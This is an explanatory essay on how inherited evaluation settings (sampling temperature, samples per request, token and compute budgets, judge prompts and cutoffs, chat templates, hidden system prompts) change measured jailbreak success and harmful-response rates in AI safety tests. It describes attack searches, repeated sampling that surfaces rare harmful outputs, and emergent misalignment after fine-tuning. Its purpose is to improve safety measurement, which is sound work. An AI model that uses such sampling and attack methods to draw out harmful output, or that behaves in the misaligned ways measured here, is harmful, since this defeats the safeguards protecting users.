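# How default settings shape the results of AI safety experiments

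## What an inherited default is and when it decides a result

AI safety experiments measure how often an AI model does something it should not do, such as helping a user commit a crime or deceiving the person it works for. Most of them test large language models, which produce text one small piece at a time. In most experiments, researchers send the model a set of test requests, collect the responses and count those that break some standard. The count depends on the model, but also on how the researchers ran it and how they read its output. Researchers rarely choose all of these settings themselves. Many come from a software library, an earlier paper or the code of a benchmark (a published set of test requests with a procedure for scoring the responses). An inherited value may well be sensible, but often nobody has checked whether another sensible value would have led to a different conclusion.

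The target model is the model being tested for safety. Few teams can label thousands of responses by hand, so an automated judge labels them, for example as harmful or harmless. The judge may be a list of phrases to search for, a classifier trained for the purpose, or another language model that follows written instructions, called the judge prompt. The harmful-response rate is the share of requests that draw a response labelled harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) describes this rate as the headline figure of a typical safety benchmark. When researchers have designed the requests to defeat the model's safeguards, they call it the attack success rate. Some experiments first fine-tune the target model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, and then measure whether it has become more or less safe.

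Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, wrote the attack success rate as a formula:

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

Here x_i is one of N test requests, y is the harmful behaviour it is meant to elicit, and f_T(x_i) is the target model's response at a length of T tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The judge, c, returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The length T is the only setting behind the result that has its own symbol. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses φ for the rest, including the system prompt, the temperature and whatever else governs the target model, but drops it when only one configuration is in play, which keeps the equations short. Published results omit settings in roughly the same way.

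### One request, from prompt to percentage

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, divides an evaluation into three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Tracing a single request shows how many settings these parts contain.

Before a target model reads a request for a fake news story, software wraps the request in a chat template, the fixed markers and spacing that separate the user's words from the model's. The software may also add a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. The temperature sets how random each pick is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. A token limit ends the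 response if the model has not already stopped.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the response to such a request is an obvious joke, a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla with a note that the story is false. A judge that searches for refusal phrases finds none and counts a successful attack. Whether a classifier flags the text depends on whether its list of harms includes misinformation, and a language-model judge's verdict depends in the same way on its prompt. A human reader might see nothing that could plausibly hurt anyone.

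Some judges return a score, say from 1 to 5, and someone has to choose the cutoff that turns it into a yes-or-no label. Someone also has to choose how to summarize the labels in a statistic. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which a new attack had a success rate of 89 percent on one model and an older attack had 31 percent. The two percentages measured different things, because the older attack got one response per request, while the new one got 392 and needed only one success among them. A request with a 1 percent chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 percent of the time.

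| Step | Settings | Where the values usually come from |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, if any | learning rate, passes over the data | training library, earlier paper |
| Prompt | choice of requests, system prompt, chat template | benchmark code, files supplied with the model, client software |
| Target model | exact version, numerical precision | provider's interface, library |
| Sampling | temperature, limits on which tokens are eligible, token limit, responses per request | model creator's configuration file, provider's interface, benchmark code |
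| Judge | judge model, judge prompt | benchmark code, earlier paper |
| Cutoff | score that counts as harmful, rules for excluding responses | earlier paper, benchmark code |
| Summary statistic | one response or best of many, method of averaging | benchmark code, earlier paper |

The sampling row shows that a default can reach an experiment indirectly. vLLM, a program for running open models, applies the sampling values in the model creator's configuration file unless the user supplies others, according to its *Quickstart*. The hosting company Together AI refers customers to the same file in *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* (2025). For Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the file sets the temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.9. This top-p value limits the model to the most likely tokens that together make up 90 percent of the probability. A comment in an older code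 example, vLLM's *Basic With Model Default Sampling*, says that the program ignores the file unless the user asks for it. Upgrading vLLM can therefore change an experiment's temperature even when the experiment's own code stays the same.

### Defaults, errors and standards

An inherited default is a setting that an experimenter takes from a library, a provider, benchmark code or an earlier paper without testing whether the result depends on it. The value may still be a good one. For example, a temperature of 0.6 is an inherited default if the experimenter copied it from a configuration file, but an ordinary design choice if they settled on it after trying several temperatures.

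An inherited default differs from a coding error, which makes a program do something its author did not intend and no competent researcher would defend. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from automated attacks, programs that search for a string of text that makes a model comply. Two widely used implementations often fail to filter out the reserved tokens that mark the structure of a conversation, so the search can end in an "attack" that no user could actually send. Such an error should be fixed, but an inherited default usually needs no fix, because the value in use and its defensible alternatives (other values that a competent researcher could have chosen for the same question) are all legitimate. The researcher only needs to check whether they give the same result.

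Some shared settings are standards that a field adopts on purpose, rather than inherited defaults. HarmBench contains one of each. Mazeika and colleagues found that response length could change the attack success rate by up to 30 percent when the judge only searched for phrases, and that earlier papers had used different lengths. They fixed the length at 512 tokens for everyone and designed a judge less sensitive to it. They justify greedy decoding, the inherited default, by its efficiency and its use in three earlier papers. A standard can also turn back into a default if a team copies the 512-token limit along with the code and applies it to a new kind of model with a new judge, without repeating the test that justified it.

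*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), which compared models with and without a safety prompt, is a case in between. The client software added a short directive against thinking to every system message it sent to one of the two models, a Qwen model. That model therefore received a system message even in the condition without a safety prompt. Calling this an error seems too strong, since the client worked as written, and the study discloses the added directive and accordingly names the condition "no safety prompt". But anyone who had read only the experiment's own prompt file would have described the condition wrongly.

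### Three degrees of effect

When a setting does matter, it may change the number, change the ranking of the models or methods, or even reverse the claim. An invented example shows all three. Two models, A and B, each answer 1,000 harmful requests, and a judge scores every response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful).

| Invented data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses scored 1 or 2 | 800 | 880 |
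| Responses scored 3 or 4 | 180 | 40 |
| Responses scored 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Harmful-response rate, cutoff at 3 | 20% | 12% |
| Harmful-response rate, cutoff at 5 | 2% | 8% |

Raising the cutoff from 3 to 5 lowers model A's rate from 20 percent to 2 percent. A modest claim such as "model A sometimes complies with harmful requests" holds at both cutoffs, but a leaderboard would rank B as safer at 3 and A as safer at 5. Suppose B is model A after safety training, and the experimenters want to know whether the training worked. A cutoff of 3 shows that it reduced harmful responses by two fifths, while a cutoff of 5 shows that it quadrupled them. Neither cutoff is a mistake. Model A often gives mildly harmful answers, while B seldom gives harmful answers but gives severe ones when it does, and a single percentage cannot express both facts.

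A claim can also reverse without a change in ranking, or hold despite one. If a company releases only models with a rate below 10 percent, both models fail at the first cutoff and both pass at the second, whichever ranks higher. How much a default affects a result therefore depends on what the experimenters want to conclude, and can't be judged from the size of the shift in the number.

Wan and colleagues provide examples of the first two degrees. They kept the responses of two Llama models fixed and changed only the judging. Raising the cutoff on one judge's 1-to-5 scale from 3 to 5 cut the attack success rate from 4.6 to 1.3 percent. Changing the judge prompt can have a larger effect, and Zhang found that wording alone shifted results by up to 24 percentage points. All eight of Wan and colleagues' judges agreed on which of two attacks was stronger, though the gap they measured ranged from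 58 to 91 points. With a gap that large, almost any choice of judge would give the same ranking.

The comparison between the two models was less robust. Llama-2 was easier to break than Llama-3 according to HarmBench's classifier (4.4 against 1.9 percent) but harder according to OpenAI's moderation tool (3.5 against 7.7 percent). The first gap is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the first author's own labels gave similar rates for the two models, 4.2 and 5.0 percent. The models probably hardly differ under this attack, and a paper that used only one of these judges could have reported a difference in either direction.

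### Why these settings escape notice

Results tables list models and attacks but rarely the temperature. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results from AI benchmarks of every kind, including safety, and checked which included the settings needed to rerun them. The temperature was missing for 93.9 percent and the token limit for 95.6 percent. Where a model's developer and an outside party had both reported results on the same benchmark, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings. Research papers report settings somewhat more often, at least in software engineering, where *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found the temperature in 29 of 85 articles and other sampling settings in 14.

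In some experiments, the researchers could not have reported a default's value because they never knew it. The study with the unexpected directive set a temperature of 0.2 and a limit of 768 tokens, but left the other sampling settings to the provider. It also kept no record of the provider's exact model version, so those conditions may now be impossible to reconstruct. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), every model on the researchers' own machines ran at a temperature of 0.7 with five other specified settings, while GPT-5 ran on the defaults of OpenAI's interface. A default of this kind produces no error message, and the output looks normal.

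Researchers also copy settings from earlier work. Of the 76 papers on attacking language models that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 5 developed their own definition of harm, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left the matter to the judge model, and 23 gave no definition. Copying also occurs in research on emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data such as insecure code. In 2025 Betley and colleagues published code in which a judge scores each response from 0 to 100 for alignment, and a response scoring below 30 counts as misaligned. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses the same cutoff and copies the judge prompts word for word. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also uses a cutoff of 30, citing "established thresholds from prior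 work", but takes its judge prompts from a different paper. Its judge must answer with a number, whereas the judge in *Trait-space Monitoring* can put a refusal under a separate label, so a score of 30 may not mean the same thing in both studies.

Researchers have a good reason to copy a cutoff, because rates obtained with different cutoffs can't be compared. But copying also makes agreement between papers weaker evidence. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports misalignment in 5.88 and 4.52 percent of coherent responses after fine-tuning on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences, and calls these rates comparable to earlier ones, including 4.01 percent after training on misaligned code. It also counts responses scoring below 30 as misaligned, and uses test prompts from Betley and colleagues. If responses that are merely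 odd score below 30, every study with that cutoff will count them as misaligned, and the rates will agree for that reason.

Repeating a measurement with the same instrument cannot expose a fault in the instrument. Munafò and Davey Smith argued in *Nature* that replication is not enough, and that a finding is less likely to be an artefact when methods with unrelated assumptions lead to it (summarised in EASE's *B – Triangulation*, 2018). Here, stronger evidence would come from a team that wrote its own judge prompt, chose its own cutoff for stated reasons, and still found misalignment in about 5 percent of responses.

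## Setting temperature, number of samples and token limits

The experimenter's settings determine how randomly the target model picks each token, how many responses it gives and where each response stops. Tests of dangerous capabilities, in which a model works through a task with software tools, add limits on the total number of tokens and on the machine that runs the tools. Any of these settings can cause an experiment to miss a harmful response that the model would give, or a task that it could solve, under different settings.

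### How greedy decoding can hide a harmful response

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the temperature, T, enters there:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are the ones the model learned in training. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the tokens' scores, which gives the most likely token more of the probability, and a higher temperature narrows them. The formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at zero. When the temperature is set to zero, software instead uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

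Suppose a model opens its response to a harmful request with either "Sorry" (probability 0.7 at a temperature of 1) or "Sure" (0.3), and that the opening settles whether it refuses. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds of "Sorry" over "Sure", which are 7/3 at a temperature of 1, to the power 1/T. The chance of "Sure" is then about 40 percent at a temperature of 2, 16 percent at 0.5 and 1.4 percent at 0.2. Under greedy decoding it is zero, so an experimenter could send the request a thousand times and record only refusals, although the model complies in 30 percent of samples at a temperature of 1.

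Greedy decoding can also err the other way, by showing compliance every time when the model refuses in 40 percent of samples. There is reason to think that greedy decoding favours refusals, so the two errors may not cancel out across many requests. Refusals tend to begin alike, while helpful answers can begin in many ways. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 of 100 harmful requests, and 87 of those refusals opened with "I'm sorry, but I". If "I'm" has a probability of 0.4 and twelve helpful openings have 0.05 each, greedy decoding gives a refusal even though most random samples would comply.

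Howard and colleagues also measured how often models repeat their greedy refusals under random sampling. They gave seven open models 2,650 prompts, noted which ones each model refused under greedy decoding, and then drew ten responses per prompt at a temperature of 2.0. On average, the models refused 91.9 percent of the refused prompts again in any one sample. But for 14.5 to 38.2 percent of those prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten samples was a coherent response that did not refuse. That range is an upper estimate of how often sampling would produce harmful responses in everyday use, because few products run at 2.0, a response that doesn't refuse may still be harmless, and about half of the prompts were ones that a model ought to answer.

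Researchers have known since 2023 that changing the decoding settings alone can make an open model produce more harmful responses. Yet Beyer and colleagues report in *Position* that greedy decoding is still the dominant choice in research on attacks and defences. They argue that it gives over-optimistic results because real chatbots sample their responses. They add that an attack tuned to succeed under greedy decoding may fail once the model samples, so the attacker's results can be too optimistic as well.

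Some providers no longer let experimenters set the temperature. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message showing that GPT-5 mini rejects a temperature of 0.2 and accepts only the default of 1. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the temperature as "ignored" for Claude Opus 4.7. An experiment that requested greedy decoding there would run without an error, and the experimenter would report a temperature that was never applied.

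### How many samples per request

If a request draws a harmful response with probability p each time, the chance of at least one harmful response in k independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each response has a 2 percent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe response in 100 independent samples is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. A model that is safe 98 percent of the time in a test with one response per request will therefore probably produce at least one unsafe response for a user who presses "regenerate" a hundred times.

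| Samples per request | Chance of at least one harmful response, p = 2% | Same, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

The p in the formula is the probability for a single request, and using a benchmark's average rate instead can give a badly wrong result. If a model always complies with 2 percent of the requests and never with the rest, its average rate is 2 percent, but a hundred samples per request would still find harmful responses to only 2 percent of them. Real models fall somewhere between this case and one where every request carries the same risk. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, about 8 percent of greedy refusals were lost in each sample. If every prompt had carried that same risk, ten samples would have turned up a lost refusal for about 57 percent of prompts, but the experiment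 found only 14.5 to 38.2 percent. Much of the risk was probably concentrated in a minority of prompts. Learning how the risk is spread requires sampling each request repeatedly and recording separate counts for each.

An experiment that compares attacks also has to use the same number of samples for each, as the earlier example of 392 responses against one illustrates. *Position* separates "single-trial" attacks, which prepare one prompt and test it once, from "many-trial" attacks, which keep querying until something works. Many-trial attacks also lead to more false alarms from the judge, since every extra response is another chance for one. Which type is worth measuring depends on the target. An attack that needs hundreds of queries may be practical against a model on the attacker's own computer, but a company that watches for repeated requests may notice it.

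### How often refusals flip

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's decision on the same request changes from one run to the next. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw) at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 responses in total. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request "flips" at a given temperature if a model's five responses to it do not all receive the same label.

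| Requests that flip at a temperature of | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 9.9% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 12.6% | 19.4% |

Which model refuses more consistently depends on the temperature. Llama is more consistent than Qwen 3 under greedy decoding but less consistent at a temperature of 1.0.

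In theory, greedy decoding should produce no flips. Part of the 7.8 percent probably comes from rounding differences when a graphics processor handles requests in batches, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Llama gave five identical greedy responses to 73.4 percent of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6 percent. Another part comes from the judge, whose temperature Larsen had left at the provider's default of 1.0. Of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses, the judge still gave mixed labels to 9.

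More flips did not mean more harm on average. The share of responses labelled as full compliance was lowest, at 3.0 percent, at a temperature of 1.0. Larsen suggests that responses sampled at higher temperatures may be less coherent. A flip can also go from compliance to refusal, when a model answers a request under greedy decoding but refuses it in a random sample. This weakens the argument that greedy decoding always makes a model look safer than it is. A more consistent problem with greedy decoding is that it doesn't show how close each decision was, so it gives no information about rare failures.

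The flip rates also depend on the kind of request. In an exploratory breakdown, 89 percent of 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label, while none of 15 self-harm requests were. The 19.4 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for an experiment on weapons requests, for example. Counting partial compliance as refusal cut the flip rate across all 20 responses from 24.9 to 11.4 percent.

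Larsen recommends drawing at least three samples per request, and more at high temperatures. Larsen treated the majority label among all 20 Llama responses as the truth and checked how often fewer samples gave the same label. One sample agreed for 92.5 percent of requests, three for 95.1 percent and ten for 97.8 percent. With the temperature held at 1.0 and the majority of five seeds as the truth, one sample agreed for 90.3 percent and three for 94.8 percent. These figures somewhat overstate how well three fresh samples would do, because the smaller samples came from the same responses that defined the truth.

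A greater problem is that the majority label hides rare harmful responses. If a request draws a harmful response 2 percent of the time, its majority label is "refusal". Three samples will reproduce that label 99.9 percent of the time but include a harmful response only 6 percent of the time. Three samples are a reasonable minimum for finding out what a model usually does with a request, but they provide almost no information about what it does occasionally.

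### Where the response stops

Mazeika and colleagues measured the effect of length on judges that search for phrases, but a short token limit can mislead any judge by cutting off the part of a response that shows whether the model complied. When they tested candidate judges for HarmBench, they included responses that begin with a refusal and then carry out the request anyway. If such a response is cut off early, it looks safe. A model can also begin with "Sure, here is" and then decline, in which case the shortened response looks like compliance.

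Token limits still vary between studies. Howard and colleagues stopped responses at 128 tokens, which is usually enough to recognise a refusal but not to tell whether a set of instructions would work. Larsen used 512, the HarmBench value. Claude Opus 5 can produce up to 128,000 tokens in one response, according to Anthropic. *Position* recommends letting the model finish and judging the full response, since that is what a user would read.

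A token limit copied from older code is especially risky with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. If the reasoning counts towards the limit, the model may run out of tokens before it begins the answer, and a judge that receives an empty response is likely to label it harmless. Most interfaces return a reason for stopping with each response, so the experimenter can count how many responses hit the limit with one line of code. If more than a few did, the experimenter should raise the limit and rerun those prompts.

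### Token budgets in tests of dangerous capabilities

Some safety experiments measure whether a model could do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, rather than whether it refuses. The model usually works as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results until it succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit. In these experiments, a tight limit biases the results towards making the model look less dangerous than it is.

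Until late 2025, a modest token limit had little effect on results, because most models got stuck long before they reached it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular then found that newer models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was typical. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) describes tests in which AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so no budget stood out as an obvious limit. An attempt at the full budget cost about $10 on average, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and repeated attempts.

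AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) expresses the effect of the token budget as a change in time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that it completes 80 percent of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a safety policy required extra safeguards above a horizon of 8 hours (an invented threshold), the choice of budget would determine whether those models needed them. The estimated trend in progress was also about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget.

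Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. AISI estimates that its simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In an earlier estimate, AISI stated the token limit that the result depends on. It estimated that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at similar cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes.

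Extra tokens do not always help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared typical published budgets with much larger ones, averaging over six models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Top of typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
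| FrontierMath | mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains have different causes. On the two software benchmarks, the typical budget was already large and the extension less than doubled it. AISI reports a gain of about 25 percent on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores stayed flat over a 600-fold increase in budget, so the budget seems not to matter on that benchmark. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

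Reaching the token limit does not prove that the limit caused the failure. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a joint exercise by government testing bodies from several countries, one model used up its 2.5 million tokens in 81 percent of its failures on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Doubling the budget hardly helped, because the model was using its tokens on approaches that did not work. The effect of a larger budget also depends on the purpose of the test. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that larger budgets raised success on Cybench but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive benchmark, where agents often used the extra budget to run more searches after they had already missed the key evidence.

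An experimenter can check a budget cheaply by running every task once at the largest affordable budget and recording when each success came. The logs then show what the success rate would have been at any smaller budget. This assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit, which may fail if the software tells it how many tokens remain. McFadyen and colleagues summarize the end of the curve as

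g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where y(B) is the success rate at the full budget, B, and g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat values below 1 as levelling off. If a model solves 40 percent of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43 percent with 50 million, g is about 10. The curve is still climbing, and 43 percent is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

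### Attempts, feedback and reasoning effort

A token budget can cover one long attempt or several short ones, and the scoring rule matters in both cases. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted a task as solved if any answer was right, which amounts to repeated sampling. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. Whether to give this feedback depends on the threat. Someone trying to break into a server can see at once whether an attempt has worked, but someone following a model's instructions for making a toxin may not find out for weeks.

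Results also vary between attempts at the same task. On the hacking benchmark InterCode, Seah and colleagues ran each task ten times, and one model succeeded in some attempts but not others on 45 of 79 tasks. The uncertainty in the average success rate shrank little after about five attempts. Five is therefore a sensible number for estimating an average, but an attacker needs only one success, so later attempts still matter for assessing that risk.

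Temperature affects capability tests too, though less predictably. Seah and colleagues varied it between 0.55 and 1.15. One model's success rate fell at temperatures above 0.85, while the other's barely changed. They suspect that other sampling settings explain the difference, because the steadier model sampled only from the 64 most likely tokens and the top 95 percent of the probability, while the other had no such limits. This is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, and nobody tested the explanation by swapping their settings.

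Many recent models also have an effort setting that controls how much work they put into a response. McFadyen and colleagues kept it at a high level throughout, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, so their results do not separate the effect of effort from the effect of the overall budget. An experiment that requests the same effort level for two generations of models may not get it. For example, OpenRouter accepts "xhigh" for Claude Opus 4.7 but automatically substitutes "high" for older Claude models.

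### Memory and processing power

An agent that writes and runs programs usually works in a container, an isolated environment with a set amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports the effect of varying those amounts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, while keeping the model, tasks and surrounding software the same. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommended resources. The gap between leading models is often smaller than that.

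Under strict enforcement, the system shut down any container that exceeded its allocation even for a moment, and 5.8 percent of tasks failed because of such infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut these errors to 2.1 percent, but the success rate stayed within the range of chance because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. With still more resources, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while success rose by almost 4, because the extra memory had begun to make the tasks easier. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of standard packages, which works on a machine with plenty of memory but runs out of memory on a smaller one before the model has written any of its solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory, so the memory limit can favour one model over another.

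On SWE-bench, a set of software repair problems, giving the agent's container five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. SWE-bench tests programming rather than dangerous capabilities, but an agent that attacks a simulated network runs in the same kind of container. If the container crashes, the attack is counted as a failure, which makes the model look safer than it is.

Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed resource allocation and the shutdown threshold separately, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used this method to reset the resources in version 4.0. They also gave every task an 8-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach. Other limits can still interfere after one has been calibrated. Claude Sonnet 5 still reached its output-token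 limit, and the maintainers had not enabled the setting that allows 128,000 tokens.

### Matching the settings to the claim

To support a claim about typical use, an experiment should copy the settings of the product people use, including its temperature, effort level and length limit. If the company does not publish them, the provider's defaults are the best available guess, and researchers should record them with the date. Averaging several samples per request then gives an estimate of what a user can expect. Greedy decoding is right for a product that uses it and is useful for finding bugs, but a harmful-response rate from greedy decoding alone shouldn't be used to estimate what users will see from a chatbot that samples its responses.

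Before claiming that something cannot happen, an experimenter should search for the worst case by trying several temperatures, setting effort to its maximum, giving the agent a machine with ample resources, and raising the token budget until the success rate levels off. The number of samples needed depends on the rarest failure that would matter. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs with probability p, an experiment needs about ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) samples of the request, which is 149 for a 2 percent failure and 2,995 for a 0.1 percent failure. No finite search can prove that something cannot happen, so the finding should state the limits of the search, as in "no success in 200 attempts at 50 million tokens each".

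A search also needs a stopping point, and one option is to base it on what an attacker would be willing to spend. Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high at small budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens only prolong attempts that would fail anyway. AISI suggests setting the budget near the point where the cost per success is lowest. That works well for estimating what an ordinary criminal could afford, but it is less suitable for ruling out a catastrophe, because a well-funded attacker might pay far more than the minimum for a single success.

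To support a claim that one model is safer than another, researchers should test both at the same settings, and preferably at a range of settings. Newer models gain more from large budgets, so a comparison at a small budget can hide the difference. If one model accepts only a temperature of 1, researchers should run the others at 1 too, and check them separately at the temperature their users get.

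## Checking the system prompt, chat template and numerical precision

A language model takes a single sequence of tokens as input, so the chat template has to join instructions, questions and earlier answers into one sequence, with markers to label each part. Each model comes with its own template, and the markers differ even between closely related models. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* compares two chat models that were trained from the same Mistral base model but mark the user's words differently. A model that receives the wrong markers still responds, but much less well.

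### What the model reads

Suppose an experimenter gives Llama 3.1 a short system prompt and asks it for the capital of France. Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation prints the resulting sequence. The right-hand column below shows who supplies each part when the Hugging Face library assembles it.

| Part of the sequence, in order | Supplied by |
|---|---|
| A marker that opens the text | template |
| The word "system" between two header markers | template |
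| "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" | template |
| "Today Date: 23 July 2024" | template |
| "You are a helpful assistant" | experimenter |
| A marker that ends the turn | template |
| The word "user" between two header markers | template |
| "What is the capital of France?" | experimenter |
| A marker that ends the turn, then "assistant" between two header markers | template |

The two date lines appear even when the experimenter supplies a custom system prompt. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, a Hugging Face user, rstaruch, printed a sequence that included both, and Meta's account replied that this was intended. In *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, another user, yuchenlin, noticed that an update to the template had introduced the lines a few days earlier. Two teams that downloaded the same model a week apart could therefore have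 tested it with different prompts.

Other templates insert a system prompt only when the experimenter supplies none. The template for a small Qwen 2 model, printed in Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, adds "You are a helpful assistant." if the first message isn't a system message. Qwen 2.5 models have a default that also names their creator, Alibaba Cloud, while Qwen 3 has no default, according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*. An experiment that compares these two generations "without a system prompt" therefore still gives one to Qwen 2.5. Another Qwen template had two defaults that differed in their safety wording. It called the model "helpful and harmless" when the request included software tools and only "helpful" when it didn't. In *system prompt*, xiezipeng asked whether someone had swapped the two, and the reply was "fixed".

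Companies that run models on their own servers can add text to the prompt that the experimenter never sees. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer, which the model must have read in its prompt. It still gave the date after Willison added a system prompt telling it to speak French. In *TO OPENAI*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user posted what appears to be the hidden text, including an instruction to avoid heavy formatting. A later version, posted in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, includes instructions to give concise answers and use a warm tone. Both texts come from users, so the wording may not be exact.

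The same thread shows that an experimenter can't always override the hidden date. A developer told several models to behave as though it was 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 gave that date, but GPT-5 mini gave 12 February, presumably the real one. This could matter in a safety test because the real date in a model's prompt is a clue that a scenario set in another year is staged.

### One attack, six configurations

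*Position* provides the fullest measurement of such details. It ran an automated search for prompts against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under six configurations, each of which a competent researcher might have used. The test set was the first 100 requests in HarmBench, and a request counted as a success if any prompt found during the search worked.

| Chat template | Filter on the prompts | Weights | Attack success rate | Changed from the first row |
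|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's | strict | 16-bit | 77% | |
| Hugging Face default | strict | 16-bit | 85% | template |
| Meta's | from the standard code | 16-bit | 78% | filter |
| Meta's | allows accented letters and other scripts | 16-bit | 73% | filter |
| Meta's | strict | 8-bit | 71% | precision |
| No system message | strict | 16-bit | 47% | system message |

According to this table, each row differs from the first in only one setting, but the paper's text describes the second row as using the standard filter as well as the Hugging Face template. If the text is right, two settings changed in that row, although the standard filter moved the rate by only 1 point when it changed alone. The text also gives the 8-bit model a success rate 14 points lower, but that figure compares 71 percent with 85 percent, results that differ in both precision and template. Precision alone accounts for 6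 points.

With 100 requests, even a 6-point difference could be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval around 77 percent runs from about 68 to 84. The two runs used the same requests, so a better test would count how many changed outcome in each direction, but the paper gives only the totals. If six requests changed from success to failure and none changed the other way, the result would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.03). If ten changed from success to failure and four changed the other way, it would be unremarkable (p = 0.18).

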